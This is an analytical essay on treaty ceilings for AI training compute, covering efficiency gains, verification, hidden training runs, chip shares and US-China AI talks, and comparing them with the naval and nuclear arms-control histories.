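If algorithmic efficiency, the capability a given amount of training compute yields, rises by a factor of *r* each year, a developer needs only 1/*r* as much compute a year later to get the same result. A ceiling of *L* meant to hold capability constant must therefore fall to *L*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years.

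Scher and colleagues take *r* to be 3, based on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 3.7 × 10²³ after three. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given result halves about every eight months, but their plausible range was 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to a yearly factor of between 1.8 and 5.3.

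| Yearly gain in efficiency | Ceiling after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²² |
| 5.3 times | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²¹ |

After five years, the highest and lowest of these ceilings differ by a factor of about 200. Later work has made the rate harder to estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the gain since 2012 came from methods that help most in large training runs, and that small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If this is right, a ceiling low enough to confine everyone to small runs could fall more slowly.

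Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with cutting the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate, and nobody setting a yearly schedule could have anticipated it.

Scher and colleagues would rather stop efficiency from rising. Their draft bans research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into faster chips, so that the ceiling could stay roughly where it is. They argue that a limit on computing alone would fail because the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would also have to shrink. If 16 H100s are safe today, the equivalent is about five after a year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to worry about ordinary home computers.

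However, a ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large clusters. The draft proposes interviewing researchers and checking where they work, which may be practical for the roughly 5,000 people its drafters count at the leading companies. They concede that a few people with ordinary equipment could pursue a new approach unnoticed. The parties would still need to be able to lower the ceiling in case some research continued despite the ban.

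Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects the ceiling to rise. He agrees that a limit on training compute would not by itself halt progress, but he focuses mainly on how the limit should end. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would set out the conditions for raising the limit. The two ideas are compatible, since governments could lower the ceiling to hold capability steady and raise it once they judged more capable AI to be safe. But if efficiency triples each year, the ceiling would have to fall by a factor of 243 over Finke's five years just to hold capability steady.

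### A cut every year

Neither earlier series of treaties cut limits nearly that fast. The nuclear powers took 19 years to lower their limit from 6,000 warheads to 1,550, and part of that fall came from changes in the counting rules. A training ceiling that fell by two thirds a year would make the same proportional cut in 15 months. Over eight years, the time between the Washington and London naval treaties, the ceiling would fall by a factor of about 6,600.

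The cuts would be deeper still measured against what developers would otherwise do, which is how Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. If that trend continued for three years while the ceiling fell by a factor of 27, the ratio of the computing developers wanted to use to the computing they could use would grow by a factor of between 1,700 and 3,400.

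Under the draft, every lasting change would need new consent from Washington and Beijing. Its review conferences would meet every three years, by which time the ceiling might need to fall 27-fold. The council could act sooner, but any dispute between its two members could delay a cut. Russia's parliament waited five years to vote on START II, but neither side's warheads became more powerful in that time. At that rate of decline, a training ceiling left unchanged for five years would become 243 times too loose.

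The alternative is a timetable agreed at the start, like START I's three deadlines. The ceiling would then fall unless both governments voted to stop it, so a hostile legislature or a bad year would not be enough to block a cut. A timetable, however, locks in a guess about how quickly training will become more efficient. Suppose the parties expect efficiency to triple each year and cut the ceiling to a third each year to match. If efficiency instead grows by a factor of 5.3 a year, after three years a developer at the ceiling could train a model that would originally have taken more than five times the initial limit. If the true factor is 1.8, the ceiling would by then be more than four times tighter than necessary, and the governments would be giving up useful AI as a result.

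New evidence could correct the timetable, but the parties might not be able to trust it. The draft's inspectors would test models from medium-sized runs for signs of progress. Those runs may use only approved techniques, so the tests would miss a method a developer had kept secret. A country with such a method would have good reason to hide it, because disclosure would bring a lower ceiling. An automatic cut based on the low end of the estimated rate of progress, with further cuts by consent, would at least limit how far the ceiling could lag behind progress if the talks stalled.

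Inspection would become more sensitive too. As the permitted computing shrinks, more of a developer's advantage comes from efficient methods, and the draft would let a rival's inspectors read the code that contains them. Inspectors could not take data out of the building, but they could remember what they read. Coe and Vaynman describe this danger of openness.

### One ceiling or shares of the chips

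The draft applies the same ceiling to every country, so its negotiators would not have to agree on a ratio. The two leading powers would still have to give up different things to comply with it.

The United States has far more computing power than China. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that about 75 per cent of the capacity in their sample was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Their figures are for March 2025 and cover perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so they are a rough guide at best. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the American advantage would no longer help in any single training run, because either country could reach the ceiling with a tiny fraction of its chips. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

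The lead in finished models is smaller. Finke puts it at about seven months.

China would also give something up, because the United States could keep running models it had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while China could not train new ones to match them. SALT I preserved an existing inequality in the same way. The country with more chips could also do more permitted training runs at once and serve more users. The American advantage would therefore shrink but not disappear, and each government could tell its critics that the other had conceded more.

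A limit on the total stock of chips would avoid some of these problems, since a country with fewer chips can do less of everything. But the rivals would have to agree on each country's share, which would revive the arguments of 1921. On the 2025 figures, an equal limit would require the United States to give up 80 per cent of its capacity if set at China's level, or let China expand its capacity fivefold if set at the American level. A ratio of 5:1 would preserve the existing balance, but it would give China a much smaller share relative to the United States than 5:3 gave Japan.

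The negotiators would also have to decide what to count. Data centres under construction raise the same difficulty as Hughes's unfinished battleships, and counting them would favour the country that was building fastest when the talks opened. Chips that an American company owns in another country could count towards either country's share. The draft's yardstick, the H100-equivalent, compares chips by operations per second and leaves out memory speed, which also affects training. Scher and colleagues think the omission matters little, but a government whose chips were strong on one measure and weak on the other would have a reason to disagree, as the admirals did over 6-inch guns.

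Any ratio would also become outdated quickly. A battleship served for 20 years, but an AI chip typically lasts only a few, so most of the equipment behind the original shares would be gone within one or two of the draft's review periods. If efficiency kept rising, the parties would also have to shrink the stock of chips by up to two thirds a year. A falling ceiling on each run would not require anyone to scrap chips. That makes it much easier to accept, but it also leaves more chips available to a government that later decides to abandon the limits.

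The draft has a small element of the second design. Its Executive Council could limit the world's annual production of AI chips to prevent a build-up. The text does not specify how the two powers would divide those chips.

### Hidden runs and legal chips

As with hidden warheads, the same amount of cheating gives a larger advantage as the limit falls. The figures below use the draft's assumptions about chip speed, including that an H100 runs at half its maximum rate.

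| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Time 1,000 H100s would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 1,300 | 117 days |
| 10²⁴ | 130 | 12 days |
| 10²³ | 13 | 28 hours |
| 10²² | 1 or 2 | 3 hours |

Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably not hard to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A ceiling of 10²⁵ is therefore already near the limit of what outsiders could police by looking for buildings. If the ceiling were 10²³, a cheat could exceed it in about three months with a cluster too small to need declaring under the draft.

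A hidden cluster of 1,300 chips that trained for 90 days would only match a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴, the same run would use ten times the permitted computing, which is equivalent to about two years of efficiency gains if efficiency triples each year. The cheating country could then copy the model onto every chip it was legally allowed to run. One hidden training run could therefore improve everything the country does with AI, while a hidden warhead adds only one warhead to its arsenal.

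Breakout could be faster still, because the draft leaves existing chips in place to run existing models. A single data centre with 100,000 H100s could do a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, a hundred times the draft's ceiling, in 12 days. These chips resemble warheads in storage, and lowering the ceiling would not reduce their number.

Inspectors could slow a breakout by making owners connect the chips with slower cables, because with the methods of 2025, chips need much faster connections to train a model than to run one. Scher and colleagues also consider switches that would let each country disable the other's chips, though they leave these out of the draft. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give the most warning, since a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided to accept a shorter warning to keep the benefits of existing AI.

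A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and first surrender or disable its large clusters. No naval or nuclear treaty in the two series required a departing party to disarm. Japan gave two years' notice in 1934 and kept its fleet. A government that had decided to race for superintelligence would have little reason to give up its clusters. The draft says that if it refused, other countries could resort to sabotage or military strikes on its data centres.

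### Computing used after training

A ceiling on training does not cover use of the trained model. Developers can often get better answers by letting a model work on a problem for longer, and this would not count as training under the draft because it leaves the model unchanged. Scher and colleagues noticed this trend in OpenAI's o-series models and warned that it could weaken their plan.

If a new way of using models improves them as much as doubling their training compute would, the ceiling for new models has to be halved again to keep capability constant. But a lower ceiling cannot offset the same gain in models that already exist. Multiple-warhead missiles similarly weakened the launcher limits of the 1970s.

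Governments could also limit how people use models, but that would require much closer surveillance, because it is harder to tell whether an existing model is helping with forbidden research than whether someone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They added that this would change if an agreement came later, and models have improved a great deal since then.

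### Countries outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up within perhaps a couple of years. A falling ceiling does not solve this, because countries outside the agreement also benefit from better methods. If efficiency tripled each year, a country with only enough chips for a 10²³ FLOP run could match the results of today's 10²⁵ FLOP run in about four years, without buying more chips.

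The draft therefore tries to keep AI chips from outsiders. Members would normally refuse to sell outsiders these chips or the machines that make them, while countries that joined could buy chips under supervision. This is a stronger inducement to join than the naval powers could offer France and Italy, which had their own shipyards. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. China's own chip industry is growing, but China would be a member. Taiwan's legal status leaves a gap, so the drafters suggest that Taiwan promise to follow the rules without signing, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

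Finke assumes that some capable countries may stay out anyway. He proposes letting members leave with four months' notice so they could stay ahead of an outsider that had acquired enough chips to rival them. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. Like the escape clause in the 1930 naval treaty, this provision could set off a chain of responses among the members. Adding a third major AI power to the council would also create the same numerical problem that complicates nuclear talks if any of the three wanted to match the other two combined.

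### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The two governments have begun to talk about AI but have not announced any talks on limiting training. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Their officials had last held such a dialogue in May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

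Expectations for the first US-China meeting on AI were modest. Paul Triolo, an analyst at a consulting firm, told Reuters that it might try to settle basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Any training ceiling would need such an agreed definition. The two teams met in September alongside trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

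When Xi visited the United States later that month, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which promise a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a line of communication for incidents. The White House statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese one uses "AI", so the American wording does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in Scher and colleagues' sense. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

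At Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Both countries could follow that rule on military use while training models of any size.

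*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes between the United States and China, and *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) describes new American restrictions on AI chips as a test of their truce. Washington is already using these controls to try to hold down China's share of the world's computing power, without accepting any limit on its own.

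## What advocates and critics of AI limits take from this history

Supporters and opponents of AI limits both cite the arms treaties. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington treaty listed by name the ships each navy had to scrap. *AI Dialogue with China*, an essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, uses the same treaty to argue that the United States should talk to China but sign nothing.

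### Whether the Washington treaty rewarded the country that left

R Street warns that a country can leave a treaty and build as it likes while its former partners hold back, or stay in and cheat secretly. Its example of a country leaving openly is Japan's exit from the Washington treaty. By its account, Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction, after the other navies had spent years planning around limits it no longer recognised.

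The dates do not support this. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. The U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934), issued the same day, noted that the treaty would stay in force until the end of 1936. Japan began building the *Yamato* in 1937.

Japan's exit from the treaty also freed its partners. Under Article XXIII of the *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, notice from one power ended the treaty for all five, and the others had two years to prepare. Time reported that Britain's navy minister asked parliament for $51.5 million for 1936 on top of the $345 million already budgeted, an increase of 15 per cent.

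R Street's argument is stronger for the period just after the limits expired. In their 1936 treaty, the United States, Britain and France agreed to keep limiting the size of ships, and the Americans did not invoke the treaty's escape clause until April 1938. For about fifteen months, Japan could start building a battleship of any size while the United States kept each of its own to 35,000 tons. But the 1936 treaty did not limit how many ships the Americans could build.

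Other writers judge the naval treaties more favourably. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) calls them an instructive example of mutual benefit, while The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes the Washington agreement as a truce in the contest for the Pacific. Whether the agreement served the United States depends on what the country would have built without it. If Congress would have paid to finish the 1916 programme, the treaty gave up the chance at a fleet about twice the size of Japan's. If Congress would have cut the funding anyway, the treaty secured British and Japanese cuts in exchange for ships that the United States was never going to finish.

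The United States stayed below its permitted naval strength for years, which favours the kinder view of the treaties, although Costlow thinks the hope of further treaties was one reason for the low spending. Records of congressional debates could help settle this, since they show how often members who opposed new ships cited the treaties and how often they cited the cost.

R Street accurately cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as an example of secret cheating. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, confirm that the Soviet Union was building up a secret biological weapons programme even as it signed, and that the work continued into the 1990s. But R Street also claims that the convention and the naval treaty failed for the same reason, that verification was difficult and leaving had few consequences. Japan announced two years ahead that it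 would leave the naval treaty, so better inspections would not have kept it in.

### Whether computing can stand in for tonnage

R Street also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because the number of parameters in a model, the values adjusted during training, does not track what the model can do. It adds that a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap.

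The main proposals, however, would count computing operations, not parameters. The naval negotiators also had to define their unit. Before 1922 each navy rated its ships by its own national system, so they created standard displacement to make new ships comparable. Even then tonnage tracked fighting power only loosely, as the quarrels over old cruisers and 6-inch guns showed. A treaty unit has to be something that both sides can measure and neither can easily evade, but it can be useful even if it is only a rough guide to power.

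The more serious problem is that the unit goes out of date quickly. Designers improved warships between 1922 and 1936, but they did not triple the fighting value of a ton every year. Daley considers training compute reasonable to monitor for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished, but he says it is "not a permanent proxy" for capability. He therefore examines a weaker arrangement than a ceiling, in which each government would declare training runs above a compute threshold in advance and could then carry them out under monitoring. If the threshold became outdated, the other side might miss a warning, but nobody would be relying on it to prevent dangerous models.

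Scharre and Lamberth found that rules based on technical details tend to become outdated when the technology is new. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but Germany later released gas from canisters instead. A ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has worked better, partly because it depends on the weapon's purpose rather than its power. A training ceiling relies on the kind of technical detail they warn about. But a rule based on purpose would be very hard to check if, as R Street says, permitted and forbidden research look alike.

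Daley contrasts missile silos, which are large and fixed, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places large computing clusters between the two. A falling ceiling on training would make clusters more like fermenters, because a forbidden run would need fewer chips each year.

Researchers could test R Street's claim by measuring how well training compute predicts the abilities of models finished in the same year, then repeating the comparison for other years to see how quickly the relationship changes. If compute explains most of the differences within a year, governments could limit it much as they limited tonnage, provided they adjusted the ceiling often. If data and training methods matter more, R Street's objection applies to training operations as well as parameters.

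### Who wants limits, and why

Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, would oppose AI arms control even if it had a perfect unit of measurement. They think China wants limits because it is behind in models and chips and would use the delay to catch up. They also expect China to cheat, because they think American law would make American companies obey a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. Like Colin Gray, they believe that rivals with opposed aims cannot meaningfully bind each other.

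They draw their history from Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and from the Soviet Union. The Washington conference is a problem for their argument because the country with the most ships under construction proposed the limits. Hughes's offer made up 45 per cent of the tonnage that the three largest navies were to scrap. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) puts the final American reduction at 771,000 tons, about nine tenths of what he had offered. According to a history published by the U.S. Department of Defense, President Harding saw political advantage in a popular cause when voters disliked high defence spending.

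The motive to save public money is weaker today. Taxpayers paid for battleships, but private investors pay for much of the computing used in AI. Dodge and Hochberg mention Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners, which they say is well behind schedule. A training ceiling would save the American government little money and anger those investors.

Some people on the leading side want restraint anyway. The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Center for American Progress urged Washington and Beijing to use their September talks to discuss slowing development, though it expected no treaty.

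The naval record supports one of Dodge and Hochberg's points, that the weaker side can gain from limits, as Japan did in 1922. Japan then kept to the agreed number of battleships, though some of its cruisers exceeded the weight limit. The Soviet Union was falling behind when it signed the INF Treaty, and it destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. But it was also running a secret biological weapons programme at the time. A government that is behind has a reason to want limits, but its rivals cannot tell from this whether it will keep them.

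Versailles is a poor comparison because the victors imposed it on a defeated country. Dodge and Hochberg also say that other governments knew about the German violations and lacked the will to respond, so better inspections would not have solved the problem. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact between the two countries could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

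Lamberth and Scharre cite evidence that supports both sides of this dispute. The political scientist James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 conflicts between 1900 and 1991, and found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. That suggests a cheat cannot count on its rival's continued restraint. But democratic institutions made some governments slower to abandon a treaty that an enemy had broken, which is close to what Dodge and Hochberg fear. Behaviour in wartime may be a poor guide to how governments build weapons in peacetime.

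It is unclear whether China wants a limit on training. Dodge and Hochberg cite its 2025 plan for global AI governance, but they describe proposals for cooperation, technology sharing and a new international organisation. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to resist any deal that would keep it permanently in second place, and thinks Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Japan's rejection of its 60 per cent share supports his prediction. The threat he proposes resembles Harding's private threat to outbuild any country that refused a deal.

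Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that inspectors could not monitor computing, because officials who enforce export controls also need to know where chips go. Their own examples show how difficult that is. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. If officials cannot trace chips, neither export controls nor a treaty will stop every violation. Export controls do have the advantage of not needing China's consent.

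The United States could test Beijing's intentions by offering to exchange registers of large data centres. If China accepted and its declarations matched what American intelligence could see, Dodge and Hochberg's case would be weaker. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because in Coe and Vaynman's model an honest government may also keep inspectors out for fear of what they would learn. If China catches up and then loses interest in limits, Dodge and Hochberg were probably right that it wanted them only because it was behind.

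### How a limit should end

Finke looked at how comparable agreements end, including START I, the Washington treaty, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None of them sets out what the parties must achieve before the whole treaty ends. They mainly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early. Finke would add "relaxation conditions", which the parties would have to meet before they raised the limit on training.

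Above all, he wants these conditions to track the real danger. He also wants them, in order of importance, to respect national sovereignty, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it has no connection to whether AI has become safer. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict.

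Technical tests can also make a system seem safer than it is. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none of them obtained harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

If governments could not agree on the conditions by the end of Finke's proposed five-year term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

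Finke calls the Washington treaty relatively successful and rates fixed terms highly for precedent. Partly because of the naval example, he would leave out a right of withdrawal if no capable country stayed outside an agreement. The treaty's text partly supports him, because no power could end the treaty before 31 December 1936, although a country at war could suspend most of its obligations.

But he wrongly writes in his appendix that Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period. Japan gave notice less than thirteen years after signing, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on the earliest possible date. The treaty was in force for about thirteen years and four months. The fixed term kept Japan in it until 1936 but did not make Japan willing to stay longer.

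An expiry date would be riskier for a ceiling that falls than for one that stays the same. Suppose the ceiling starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and falls by two-thirds each year. If the agreement lapsed after five years, a developer with a data centre of 100,000 H100 chips could complete a training run about 24,000 times larger than the final ceiling in 12 days. New START's expiry did not allow an increase on that scale.

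The parties could avoid this by keeping the last ceiling in force until they agreed on a new one. The Washington treaty worked roughly this way, since it would have continued past 1936 if nobody had given notice. Finke would object that governments are less likely to sign, and more likely to cheat, if they have no acceptable way out. He proposes a notice period of four months, which is shorter than those in about 70% of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. Comparing treaties that lapse unless renewed with treaties that continue unless someone objects could show whether the second kind attracts fewer members or is violated more often.

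Whether the ceiling should rise or fall is a separate question that depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient and whether safety methods withstand determined attacks.

### Monitoring that doubles as spying

Daley thinks better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Analysts could use AI to combine a country's compliance reports with satellite images, power use, hiring and scientific publications. Even reports that confirm only that each training run was legal might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected country also has to consider what a rival could later learn from stored data with better AI. It may therefore share less, which leaves the other side less certain and gives critics there a reason to demand more access.

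He finds an example of that last step in the debate over banning nuclear tests. A country could muffle a bomb's seismic signal by exploding it in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how practical it was depended on assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easy, and supporters stressed how hard it would be.

With battleships, the naval powers avoided this problem because, as Scharre and Lamberth suggest, each navy could watch the others build. Nuclear negotiators found partial solutions. The factory sensor under the INF Treaty and the warhead covers under New START let inspectors answer a narrow question without seeing a weapon's design. Daley wants AI monitoring to have this quality, which he calls "filterability", and wants the inspected country to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept.

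Data centres are a harder case, because their records build up over time and analysts can combine them with other information. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but adds that it does not show the approach would work against a hostile state. In a tougher trial, skilled analysts would get several months of compliance data from a real computing cluster and try to work out what they could about the models trained there. If they learned little of value, Daley's warning would be much less convincing.

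He suggests that the two countries run joint technical trials before their negotiating positions harden. The Group of Scientific Experts did similar work on detecting nuclear tests, but it took two decades, and he does not think there is that much time for AI.

R Street also wants more technical expertise in the talks. It complains that China sent diplomats without technical backgrounds to the dialogue held under Biden, and that the Treasury is the wrong department to lead the American side. The naval conferences only partly support this. Technical experts agreed on the tonnage figures in 1921, but the powers failed to agree in 1927, when political leaders deferred to their admirals, and succeeded in 1930 after civilians took charge.

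### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Daley applies the lessons of nuclear arms control to verification but not to strategy. Some nuclear treaties rested on parity and on each side's ability to destroy the other. If a lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, the leading country might see no comparable reason to stop.

Writers disagree about how far to take the comparison between AI and arms control. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some people find it useful for understanding competition in AI, while others think it distracts from the new rules that AI needs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the history of arms control an inadequate model. It quotes a warning from the AI company Anthropic that systems such as the one for the INF Treaty took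 decades to build, and that the world does not have that long.

That warning applies more to inspections than to limits. The delegates signed the Washington treaty less than three months after Hughes's opening speech. They could move quickly because they already had a rough idea of what each navy was building. How fast governments could agree on a training ceiling would depend heavily on whether engineers had working ways to monitor chips before the talks began.

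*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. Hatz lists the usual objections to the comparison, including AI's many civilian uses, the leading role of private companies, the speed of progress and the lack of agreement about the dangers. She argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts, shows mistakes to avoid and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

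One of her examples is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. According to a study in her review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to secure American dominance. China might see a training ceiling the same way if the United States could keep using more powerful models it had already trained. Hatz also describes the limits of comparing chips with uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and nuclear technology has no direct equivalent of a trained model that anyone can copy.

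Her review describes how researchers use the analogy, but it cannot establish that the analogy leads to better policy. She included only works that drew on nuclear history for advice, which leaves out researchers who found the comparison useless and ignored it.

Scharre and Lamberth prefer an older precedent. Between 1874 and 1938, the leading military powers met in at least 17 years to discuss limits on weapons, many of them produced by the industrial revolution. The powers tried to restrict submarines, aircraft and poison gas without restricting engines or chemistry. These talks are a good model for limits on particular military uses of AI, which are Scharre and Lamberth's main concern, but they are less useful for a training ceiling, which would restrict the underlying technology.

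Advocates and critics of AI limits judge proposals by whether states want a limit and whether they could make it work. States are more willing to restrict a weapon that seems horrible or destabilising and has little military value. A limit is more practical when its terms are clear, few countries need to agree and each can see whether the others comply. A ceiling on AI training would be clear and could begin with two countries, but both may think AI too valuable to restrict. High military value makes a limit less likely but does not rule it out. Governments also valued battleships highly, yet Scharre and Lamberth credit the naval treaties with 14 years of limits.

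If the nuclear precedent is the better guide, the American and Chinese governments can be expected to begin with warnings and emergency contacts and reach limits only years later. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed SALT I. Under the naval precedent, a quick agreement is possible once the leading country offers to give up part of its advantage. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 fits the nuclear pattern so far.
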